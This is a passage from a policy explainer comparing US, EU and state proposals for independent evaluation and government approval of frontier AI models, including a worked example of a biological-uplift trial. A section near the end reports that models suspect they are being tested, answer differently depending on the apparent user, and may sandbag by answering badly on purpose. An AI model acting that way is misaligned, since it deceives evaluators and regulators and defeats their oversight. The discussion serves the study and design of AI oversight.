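Because the IVO sends its report to the developer and the government at the same time, the developer cannot delay bad news or decide how the government first hears it. Anthropic, by contrast, had a chance to redact or edit METR's reviews of the company before publication. But Section 5 does not forbid an IVO from showing the developer a draft. The later opinion goes only to the developer, which could hold it from 22 June to 1 July before passing it on.

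In the example, the June report might recommend a hands-on test of the model's laboratory help and a filter until the results are in. If an August update made the model much better at explaining why a culture had failed, the IVO might decide that the filter no longer sufficed. It would also owe a supplemental report if it found that its earlier finding of acceptable safeguards was no longer valid, or that information the developer had given the government was no longer accurate. For instance, it would owe one if the developer had reported that the filter was on for all staff and the IVO learned that one team had switched it off.

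The seven-day deadline runs from the IVO's conclusion, not from the update, so it starts only once the IVO's monitoring has caught the problem. Developers have to publish only the regular reports, so the public might not hear about the August problem until the next one, which could appear as late as 31 December.

The Under Secretary could order an **ad hoc assessment** at any time to check an earlier finding, to see whether the developer has carried out a recommendation, or to follow up on a significant change in risk. An incident like the Hugging Face attack would be an obvious reason to order one. A major change to a model would be another, because regular reports follow a fixed schedule and a developer could release a new model months before the next report.

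If the IVO decides that a model's safeguards are inadequate "in a manner that poses an imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then consider an emergency order against the model. An IVO that reached this conclusion on 10 August would have until 13 August, four days before the supplemental report was due. The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending", which leaves the IVO to decide how near a catastrophe has to be.

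A serious problem that is not imminent has weaker consequences. Section 5 penalises a developer that fails to retain an IVO, grant it access, reply or publish, but not one whose safeguards the IVO finds inadequate. On a literal reading, a developer could reply that it intends to do nothing, receive an opinion that this is inadequate, and forward both documents on time without breaking Section 5. The Under Secretary's regulations must include provisions on "circumstances mandating corrective action", so they could make some fixes compulsory. Otherwise the pressure to fix the problem would come from publicity and the threat of an emergency order.

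### When mitigation is acceptable

The IVO judges all this against one standard, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. In its simplest form, a model passes if:

anticipated benefits > probability of catastrophe × size of the loss

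Suppose a model should bring $20 billion of benefits in a year, and the only catastrophe it could contribute to is an engineered pandemic that would cost $10 trillion. The two sides are equal at a probability of 0.2%, or one in 500. An IVO might estimate the probability by multiplying three numbers:

serious attempts per year × chance of getting past the safeguards × added chance of success with the model's help

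With two attempts a year, a 10% chance of getting past the safeguards and a 0.5% added chance of success, the added chance of a successful attempt is 0.1% a year. The expected loss is $10 billion, half the $20 billion in benefits, so the safeguards are acceptable. If the chance of getting past them is 25%, the safeguards are not acceptable, because the expected loss rises to $25 billion and exceeds the benefits.

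The uncertainty is much larger than that. If each of the three numbers could be three times higher or lower, the probability would lie between about 0.004% and 2.7%, and the expected loss between about $370 million and $270 billion, so two competent IVOs could reach opposite verdicts from the same evidence.

Experts can estimate how often the filter fails by attacking it, and a trial with novices can estimate how much the model helps in a laboratory, but neither test can show how many people will attempt an attack next year. Showing from experience, with 95% confidence, that the yearly risk of a catastrophe is below 0.2% would take about 1,500 years without one (3 ÷ 0.002, by a standard statistical rule), assuming the model, its safeguards and its users stay the same.

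The wording creates further difficulties:

- **It counts all of the benefits but only some of the harms.** Every anticipated benefit goes on one side, but only catastrophic risk goes on the other. Ordinary fraud and harm to individual users would not count against the model.
- **More useful models may be more dangerous.** A model with $500 billion of yearly benefits could pass with a 5% yearly chance of the $10 trillion pandemic.
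- **Cheap precautions may be optional.** Suppose a $50 million filter would halve the risk in the first calculation, saving $5 billion in expected losses. The model already passes without it, and the IVO has to recommend only the actions "necessary to achieve" an acceptable level.
- **The bill gives no common unit.** It does not specify how to weigh deaths against money, or whether the developer's profits count as benefits.

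American negligence law often handles the third problem better. Under Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula, a person is negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. That test would require the filter.

There is still a case for weighing benefits against risks. A rule that allowed no catastrophic risk would probably forbid every frontier model, and some benefits, such as faster vaccine development, themselves reduce catastrophic risk. Requiring an IVO to write down its estimates also lets others dispute them. The word "ensure" may also require a margin of safety. An IVO that interpreted the word strictly would not accept the first calculation, because the plausible losses are so much larger than the benefits.

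To get a licence, applicants must propose their own measurements and methods and satisfy the Under Secretary that these are adequate. The Under Secretary must also set minimum requirements for assessments, and could use these powers to set a common method for estimating the probabilities, or to require specific safeguards where no estimate is reliable. Without measures like these, the verdict would depend heavily on which IVO the developer had hired.

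### The revised FRONTIER Act

The June discussion draft would have had the director of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation oversee the licensing of examiners, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The July bill gave that job to the new Under Secretary. LegiScan lists three Republicans and three Democrats as the bill's sponsors, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan.

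Trahan released another version in late 2026. The main change that Hashim and colleagues describe is that the revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, whereas the July bill would have overridden state frontier AI laws such as California's, New York's and Illinois's. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version, though Trahan has said that the two are still talking.

The revised bill still relies on IVOs and has no binding federal safety standards. Hashim and colleagues do not mention the reporting timetable or the benefit test, so the July wording on both may have changed. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

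### Evaluators inside the company

California's ASSURE Act, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December 2026, would place state-assigned evaluators inside large developers. Under the July FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the developer chooses among licensed IVOs.

According to Bauer-Kahan's summary, the developer itself would have to assess each frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and again before release. The embedded evaluators would provide "independent oversight", but the summary does not specify whether they would decide if the safeguards are adequate or mainly check the developer's assessment. It also does not give a standard like the federal benefit test. It describes "substantive requirements" in addition to the transparency duties of SB 53, which suggests more than a compliance audit.

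An evaluator who works in the developer's building could notice a rushed test or an unusual exception as it happens, while the developer can still change its plans, whereas an IVO might learn of it only from the records. But evaluators who share an office with a developer's staff for years may come to see risks as the staff do. Having the state assign evaluators reduces one source of pressure on them, because the developer cannot replace a strict evaluator with a more agreeable one.

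The California bill would also give evaluators more to examine. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) describes it as extending the state's rules to more companies and to model development. Mowshowitz reports that the bill lowers the training threshold to 10^25 operations and treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as a catastrophic risk. The July FRONTIER Act would cover that process only if it met the Act's general definition of catastrophic risk. To meet the California bill's size test, a company must spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, so a start-up with no sales could have evaluators in its offices.

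### Anthropic's circulated bill

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the bill would require outside evaluators to assess both a company's models and its practices for catastrophic risk. This scope is arguably broader than the one the July FRONTIER Act gives an IVO, because it includes the models themselves.

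The evaluators would not need a licence, however, and could certify their own qualifications. The Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model, so an evaluator would apply whatever standard it and its client found reasonable. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

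An evaluator's finding would also carry little legal weight. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court with a case separate from the evaluator's, and the court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Under the July FRONTIER Act, by contrast, an IVO's finding of imminent risk would go straight to the official who can issue an emergency order.

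| | July FRONTIER Act | ASSURE Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner | Licensed IVO that the developer retains | Evaluators whom the state assigns to the company | Outside evaluators who certify themselves |
| Subject | Framework, governance, monitoring and mitigation | Oversight of the developer, which assesses its own models first | Models and company practices |
| Standard | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | State requirements | No government standard |

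Hashim opposes the draft but says it improves on the FRONTIER Act in some respects. It has good provisions on company security and addresses containment failures and the risks of automating AI research. Hashim attributes the draft's caution to Anthropic's experience as the target of what he calls a "capricious executive branch". This is the best argument for the design, since a government that licenses examiners and defines safety could use those powers to punish a company it dislikes, and an independent court offers some protection. But it does not explain the weakest part of the draft, which is that it leaves evaluators unlicensed, because a court could protect a company from an unfair order even if evaluators were licensed.

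### Positions on the designs

Anthropic's October draft was milder than its earlier proposal. In June, the company had called on Congress to require independent safety testing and authorize the government to block or delay dangerous deployments (Quartz, 2026). After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the draft's language on overriding state laws was "not precise enough". According to Hashim, Cimino suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

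OpenAI has not committed to one design. According to Semafor, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote in September that Congress should show "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection" and legislate before it adjourned. OpenAI's reason was that its own models had opened "a new chapter in AI capabilities".

The company had earlier published a blueprint for a federal law that includes outside audits and evaluations of severe risks. The Institute for Security and Technology criticised the blueprint for listing obligations that really form a sequence "with unstated prerequisites". The July FRONTIER Act partly addresses that kind of criticism, because developers do not need an IVO until one exists with capacity for their work. This also means a long delay before the first report.

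Individual employees have gone further than their companies in supporting the ASSURE Act. Mowshowitz reports that Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supports the bill based on what he has heard, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind hopes Google will support it. Mowshowitz also endorses the bill, expecting its drafters to fix some technical problems.

Supporters of independent verification welcomed the July FRONTIER Act. Fathom, a nonprofit, called it "the most complete federal framework yet" for checking frontier AI, and argued that models' abilities are growing faster than people's means of controlling them. Fathom wants a competitive market of verifiers and sponsored California's SB 813, so it was praising an approach it already promoted. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes frontier AI auditing, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" but asked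 for further improvements. Purser criticized Anthropic's draft as unable to "evolve in time".

Safety groups were more divided. Much of their opposition to the June draft concerned its effect on state law. Roll Call (2026) reported that Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called the draft's override of state law a "generational mistake", while Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control. ARI responded to the July version with *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

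The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, which meets Carson's objection but not the groups' other main demand. In a letter to Senate leaders that ARI (2026) published on 16 September, the groups asked for mandatory independent evaluation and binding safety standards set by the government. They argued that companies had not been fully transparent about incidents with unreleased models and could not be trusted to write their own rules.

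The July bill would transfer the final judgement from the companies largely to the IVOs, using a test that depends on guesses about rare events. Government standards could set simpler tests. An IVO can determine much more reliably whether a filter withstood 500 hours of expert attack than whether a pandemic has a one-in-500 chance of happening. Such standards would need frequent revision as models and attacks change. A developer could also meet all of them while missing a danger that nobody had listed, so it would make sense to keep the IVO's broader judgement as well.

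## Outside testing of the models themselves

Under the July FRONTIER Act, an IVO could judge a developer's safeguards without running its own tests. Under the European Union's Code of Practice, developers should have independent outsiders test a model before it goes on the market, unless one of two exceptions applies. A Massachusetts bill would require an outside evaluation at least every 120 days, but the bill will lapse unless the legislature passes it by 5 January 2027.

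### The European duty

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Developers could do all of this with their own staff. In Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the Safety and Security chapter of the Code, signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test the model as well, to the same scientific standard as the company's own teams.

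A full risk assessment triggers the outside testing requirement. A signatory must carry one out before it puts a model on the market, and again when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. Further training, a new tool, more computing power for each answer or a serious incident can all provide such grounds. The signatory must also reassess its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model has not changed. It can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that still holds.

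Suppose a developer releases a model in March and wants to let it operate laboratory robots from September. The robots could change the biological risk, so the developer would have to reassess that risk with outside evaluators before offering the feature. It could probably reuse its March results on harmful manipulation.

The duty applies to each systemic risk separately. A specialist in computer security may not be qualified to assess biological risks, so a developer may need several evaluators. Each must have significant expertise in the risk and experience in evaluating models, keep information secure, and agree to protect any commercial secrets it needs to see. The Code doesn't require evaluators to be licensed. The developer chooses the evaluator and explains its choice in the Model Report, which it gives the AI Office when it releases the model.

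The Code entitles evaluators to "adequate" access, information, time and computing power. Depending on the test, access can include the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most risks and methods. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' questions or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass the test. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) objects that the Code does not specify what appropriate access means in practice.

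The developer decides whether the risks are acceptable, and the evaluators cannot veto that decision. The developer must explain in its Model Report whether and how the evaluators' findings influenced the decision. It must also include any reports from the evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so the AI Office can examine more than the scores.

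Outside testing continues after release. Signatories must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its written reasoning where available, and to the equivalent version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators apply under criteria the developer publishes. The developer may not retaliate against those who follow the Code's rules of conduct, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. The Code does not define "adequate", so a developer might argue that two evaluators are enough.

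### The two exceptions

A signatory can skip outside testing for a risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. The signatory must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

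This exception suits small models and minor updates. A developer could hardly use it for the main dangers of a new flagship model, because it usually advertises that model as more capable than the last.

Under the Code's exception, a reference model can qualify even if it has never had an outside evaluation, as long as it was on the market before July 2025, the developer knows enough about it, and there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This is looser than the summary in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which describes the exception as covering a model "already proven comparably safe".

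A newer model that skipped outside testing under the same exception can also become a reference model once it passes its developer's own assessment. If each of ten successive versions scored one point higher than the last, and the developer dismissed each increase as minor, the tenth would score ten points above the last model that outsiders tested. The AI Office could object that the total increase is material if it noticed the pattern.

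The other exception applies when a signatory searches early and still fails to appoint a qualified evaluator. The Code's example of a sufficient search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. A signatory that uses this exception must explain in its Model Report why it had no evaluator, and allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exception doesn't mention pay or working conditions, so a signatory might still qualify if its poor terms were the reason nobody applied.

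Similarly, policy researchers Soder and Oueslati (March 2025) called for compulsory outside assessment in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, with an exemption only after a four-week search for an assessor had failed. They argued that evaluators have so much freedom in choosing their methods that a company testing its own model can bias the result. The EU already requires outside checks on syringes and boilers, and small firms that build on a model lack the bargaining power to demand evidence from its developer. Industry representatives opposed the proposal.

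Soder and Oueslati expected that an exemption for failed searches would give new evaluation companies enough certainty to enter the market. They also wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators, but the Code doesn't provide for accreditation.

### Signatories and non-signatories

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the duty to use outside evaluators. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The large Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, were not on the Commission's list of signatories in August 2025.

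Companies that do not sign the Code of Practice must still comply with Article 55. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says they can use "other appropriate methods" to do so. The Act requires these methods to be adequate and has the Commission assess them. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggested that these companies compare their measures with the Code's and explain any gaps.

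Meta could therefore argue that thorough internal testing is enough, since Article 55 does not mention outsiders. The Commission could reply that the article requires state-of-the-art methods, and that these now include independent testing because Meta's main competitors have agreed to it.

This dispute has had practical consequences since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties, including by demanding access to a model. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In their statement accompanying the Commission's text, the experts who chaired the drafting recommended reviewing the Code about every two years.

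### The Massachusetts bill

Section 164 of the Massachusetts Senate's *Amendment S.3228* (2026), the Senate's version of a large economic development bill, would require independent AI evaluations. Mendelsohn (2026) describes the provision, which few people outside the state have noticed, in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*. Senator Rush proposed the requirement in July in an amendment, the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026). State senator Will Brownsberger's web page, *Economic Development Bill*, lists it among the amendments the Senate adopted. The Senate later renumbered the bill's sections, and the details below follow Rush's amendment.

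A large frontier developer would have to publish a risk report at least every 180 days, covering its released models and any internal model materially more capable than those. It would have to engage an independent evaluator within 30 days of each report, and an evaluation would have to take place at least every 120 days in any case.

A developer that publishes reports as rarely as the bill allows would probably need about four evaluations a year, one soon after each report and one between reports. A developer that publishes every 120 days would probably need only three.

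The evaluator would have to:

- assess each type of catastrophic risk, considering the models' capabilities, the likely threats and the developer's safeguards
- assess how far the models can automate AI research, and whether that makes catastrophic risks larger or harder to manage
- review the developer's latest risk report, including its methods and redactions, and state any disagreement with its conclusions.

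Brownsberger's page calls this "in-depth, independent safety testing", but the amendment is less clear. It gives the evaluator access to the developer's most capable models but never explicitly requires the evaluator to run tests. An evaluator that only studied the developer's own results might still comply, although it would have trouble defending that as an "independent" assessment of what a model can do. The European Code is firmer because it requires outsiders to "conduct model evaluations" themselves.

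| | EU Code of Practice | Massachusetts Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | Not yet law |
| Timing | Before release, after material changes, and usually every six months for the most capable models | At least every 120 days |
| Evaluator's task | Test the model | Assess catastrophic risks, with access to the model |
| Models in internal use only | Coverage unclear | Covered if materially more capable than released models |
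| Exceptions | Similar model, or no evaluator found | None |

The evaluation duty would begin on 1 January 2027 or 180 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The first risk report would be due 180 days after the act takes effect. If the act took effect on 15 January 2027, the report would be due by 14 July, so an evaluator who started before then might have no report to review.

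Anthropic and the advocacy groups Encode and Secure AI Project support the Massachusetts text, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that its support put Anthropic at odds with other big technology companies. In letters to lawmakers, OpenAI proposed annual audits like those in Illinois and warned against "fragmented oversight".

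The amendment would also require an annual compliance audit, which would largely duplicate the one in Illinois. OpenAI's complaint applies better to that audit than to the evaluations, which Illinois does not require.

The bill may fail for reasons unrelated to AI. Mendelsohn reports that the House passed its version, which had no frontier AI provisions, by 148 votes to 2 on 8 July, and that the Senate passed its own on 24 July. On 30 July, the chambers appointed six legislators to negotiate a joint text. They include Senator Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions. Healy (2026) explains in *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore* that new rules allow the legislature to vote on such texts after its usual 31 July deadline.

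The negotiators were still talking on 3 December. Representative Michlewitz, a House negotiator, said lawmakers might not finish all 12 bills in such talks, while Senator Rodrigues, on the Senate side, was optimistic. The House negotiators would have to accept AI rules that the House bill did not contain.

### A biological-weapons evaluation, step by step

Suppose an evaluator must test whether a new model could help someone with little laboratory experience produce a dangerous virus. The trial below is invented, but its steps follow the Code.

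The evaluator begins with a **threat model**, a description of who might cause the harm and how. Biologists and security specialists decide how much money, training and time the attacker has, and where such people usually fail. In this case, they imagine someone with a biology degree, a modest budget and six months. They conclude that the main obstacle is practical skill, which a textbook quiz like the one in the audit example would not measure.

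The cheapest **tasks** are written questions about why an experiment went wrong, which the evaluator also gives to specialists for comparison. If the model does well, experts grade its longer answers to realistic problems. The most informative and expensive task is a laboratory trial in which novices work with a harmless organism that demands similar skills to a dangerous one. The Code accepts all these methods and also requires open-ended testing, since a fixed list of tasks will miss dangers that nobody has thought of.

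The evaluator then tries to bring out the model's full ability, a process called **elicitation**. A model that refuses to answer gets a low score even if it has all the knowledge an attacker needs, so the evaluator uses a version that does not refuse, gives it suitable tools and time to reason, improves the instructions and perhaps trains it further. Under the Code, this effort must at least match what the attackers in the threat model could do.

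The number of attempts a model is allowed also affects its score. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) mentions published weapons-related evaluations that report "pass@5", the share of tasks a model solves at least once in five attempts. A model that solves a task 30% of the time would succeed at least once in five independent attempts about 83% of the time (1 − 0.7^5). The higher figure is the right one for an attacker who can recognise a correct answer, but a novice who cannot tell good advice from bad might gain much less from the extra attempts.

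A **comparison group** shows how much of the success is due to the model. The evaluator randomly assigns 120 novices to two groups of 60. One group may use only the internet, and the other may also use the model. Twelve people (20%) in the first group and 21 (35%) in the second complete the laboratory task, so the model appears to raise the success rate by 15 percentage points.

In January 2024, OpenAI published the results of such a trial, using written tasks, with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Participants with access to GPT-4 scored higher on accuracy, by an average of 0.88 points on a ten-point scale among experts and 0.25 among students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

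The evaluator or developer should set the threshold before anyone sees the results. The developer's framework here calls for stronger safeguards if a model raises novices' success rate by more than 20 points. The measured increase is below that, but with only 60 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 31 points. The true increase may be zero or well above the threshold. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus five points would take about 600 people in each group.

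Whether the model passes therefore depends on how the developer treats uncertainty. It passes on the best estimate alone, but the Code requires a safety margin that allows for the limits of the test, so a careful evaluator would report that it could not rule out a result above the threshold. The developer could then add a filter, and the evaluator would test whether skilled attackers can get past it.

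In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. In one of Anthropic's trials, people using the model scored 63% on a written plan for acquiring a biological weapon, compared with 25% for people without it.

### Models that suspect a test

In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In one alignment test, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be under evaluation. A model that behaves well because it suspects it is being tested may behave differently in ordinary use.

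The figure does not show that the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. It also covers only tests. If the model suspected an evaluation just as often in ordinary use, its test behaviour might still be a fair guide to its ordinary behaviour.

There is more direct evidence that a model's beliefs about its audience affect how it responds. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, describes an August 2026 study by Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory. The researchers gave models the same tasks but changed the apparent identity of the user. When the user seemed to work for an AI company, the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do, according to Jacob Steinhardt,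 who leads Transluce. He said the field doesn't really know how to solve this problem.

Test awareness does the most damage to tests of how a model tends to behave, such as whether it would deceive its developer. It can also distort tests of ability. In the virus example, a model that recognised the purpose of the questions could deliberately answer badly, which is called sandbagging. One check is to train the model briefly on correct answers. If its score then rises sharply, it may have been sandbagging.

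Evaluators disagree about the best remedy. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, wants to sample a model's behaviour "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Steinhardt objects that random samples of real use do not reveal new problems before they happen. A sample of past use would show little about a model that nobody has used yet, so sampling can only supplement pre-release tests.

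Testers can also find and suppress the internal activity associated with a model suspecting that it is being tested. When Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, some kinds of bad behaviour became moderately more common. Outside evaluators can do this only with access to the model's internal calculations, which the Code lists as something they may need but does not guarantee in every case.

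### Short tests and uncertain predictions

Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators often have too little access, information and time, which can make their tests less rigorous. METR had 10 business days with Opus 5.5, half the 20 that the Code gives as an example. Even 20 would be too few for a laboratory trial in which novices must learn techniques and repeat failed experiments.

Evaluators can save time by preparing tasks and recruiting participants in advance, or by starting with an early version of the model. But the early version may be less capable than the released one, so someone has to check whether the results still apply. Access after release helps with slower studies, but by then the public is already using the model.

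Evaluators also need to talk to the developer's staff, however much time they have. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors can achieve no more with a million documents than with none, because "these auditors need access to people, primarily". The Massachusetts amendment would entitle evaluators to ask relevant questions and receive reasonable answers. The Code mentions information and engineering support but gives evaluators no similar right to question staff.

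Even a long and honest test predicts harm imperfectly. Novices who can grow a harmless organism might still fail with a dangerous one, and a real attacker might be more patient than a volunteer. Users may also connect the model to tools that the evaluator never tried. The Code tries to address this by requiring evaluators to test the model with tools like those its users will have, and a new assessment when the model's abilities or uses change materially.

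A test that finds a problem is usually stronger evidence than one that finds none. If a model guides several novices through a task that similar people could not complete without it, the evaluator has shown that the model helps. If the novices fail, they might still have succeeded with a better prompt or another month of practice. If 200 expert attempts to get past a filter all fail, the true success rate for such attempts could still be as high as 1.5% (3 ÷ 200, at 95% confidence), and a popular model may face many thousands of attempts.

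## Government testing and approval before release

Under the European Code, a developer may release a model even if its outside testers think the risk is too high. Two new proposals in the US Congress would give the government the final decision. The SAFE AI Act would place federal evaluators inside the companies, and the MONITOR Act would require developers to get federal approval before releasing an advanced model. Neither is law, but governments already have some oversight of models. US agencies test models under voluntary agreements, the European Union's AI Office can demand access to a model, and China requires a security assessment before a chatbot opens to the public.

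### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published a discussion draft of a bill on frontier AI safety on 2 December 2026. In their press release, carried by Targeted News Service, they call it the "boldest, most comprehensive legislation to date" on the subject.

Hashim and colleagues explain that government evaluators would test a model before the company deployed it to customers or its own staff. The model would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

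In the audit example, employees used a new model before its biological-weapons test had finished. Under the SAFE draft, federal evaluators would have to test the model before those employees could use it. The evaluators could presumably reject a quiz based on textbooks and ask for a practical test. A federal standard would set the pass mark instead of the company's framework.

Maloy makes a modest case for the bill, arguing in the announcement by the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs that companies should show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. Testing before internal use goes further and is closer to what the coalition behind ARI's September letter wanted. The coalition, which includes Consumer Reports and Common Cause, asked for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment.

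The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. It could also require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

A limit on inputs is easier to enforce than a limit on capabilities, because a company knows how much computing power it is about to use but not what the finished model will be able to do. But as algorithms become more efficient, capabilities can grow faster than the limit on inputs suggests. Suppose CAISI let a company triple its training compute each year. If the compute needed for a given performance kept halving every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated for 2012 to 2023, each operation would achieve about 2.8 times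 as much after a year, and the company's effective compute would grow about 8.5 times. A limit on capabilities avoids this problem, but it needs a reliable measure of capability and a rule for what happens to a model that exceeds the limit.

Another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would give federal evaluators some of the data they need to set such limits. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it would let them request a developer's internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of how much work the AI completes without human review. It would also require federal pre-release tests to measure whether a model can carry out AI research by itself.

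Most of the SAFE draft's measures would take effect 18 months after enactment. If it became law on 1 March 2027, they would take effect on 1 September 2028, eight months after the Illinois audits begin. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem.

The Secretary of Commerce would be able to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, which Jacobs describes as a targeted power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Until the evaluators arrived, the Secretary would have to learn of the danger from voluntary tests, incident reports or whistleblowers. Some delay is reasonable because the government has to write standards and hire people who can apply them, but evaluators could start observing and testing before the standards were ready.

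### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. His press release promises oversight of the "most dangerous" AI development. In September, he had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). The bill would instead have IVOs do the testing and a new regulator in the Commerce Department decide whether to approve the model.

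Hashim and colleagues call this a "full-on licensing regime", but they do not specify its deadlines or appeals process. The deadlines below are invented to show how an application might proceed.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer gives an IVO access to its finished model |
| 28 | The IVO reports that persistent users can get past the filter for biological-weapons requests |
| 35 | The developer applies for approval anyway and encloses the report |
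| 95 | The regulator refuses, after a 60-day review |
| 125 | The developer has rebuilt the filter, and the IVO has tested it again |
| 155 | The regulator approves the model, after a 30-day review |

The developer could have saved about five weeks by fixing the filter before applying, even if the regulator had still spent 60 days on the application. Saving that time gives companies a good reason to take an IVO's findings seriously, which they would not have if they only had to publish them.

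The effect of an approval requirement depends heavily on what happens if the regulator misses a deadline. US drug law uses two rules. A company may start a clinical trial 30 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objects, but it may not sell a new drug until the FDA approves it. An overworked AI regulator would let untested models through under the first rule and delay safe ones under the second.

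Unless the bill provided otherwise, a developer could challenge a refusal in federal court under the Administrative Procedure Act. The judge would decide whether the regulator had acted arbitrarily or broken the law, without retesting the model. A developer that won would usually get a new decision from the regulator rather than an approval, and by then a competitor might have released something better. An appeal is therefore more useful for stopping a pattern of unfair refusals than for getting one model released on time.

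### Other federal proposals

In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing by the Department of Energy in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Developers could not release an advanced model without taking part, but the model would not have to meet a set standard. The bill's stated purpose was to give Congress "empirical data" for later decisions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, supports the bill as a first step. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, MIRI says it values the precedent of "imposing costs, even small ones, on AI development when necessary".

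Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed much stricter rules in September. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats take control in January 2027, but President Trump could still veto the bill.

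The power to block a model also has support outside the progressive wing. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would grant this power and impose a legal duty of care on AI companies. The bill would also have overridden state AI laws, whereas none of the three main December proposals would override a stronger state law.

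### What US agencies do now

CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with it on 29 August 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *US AISI*. That November, the institute and its British counterpart published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026.

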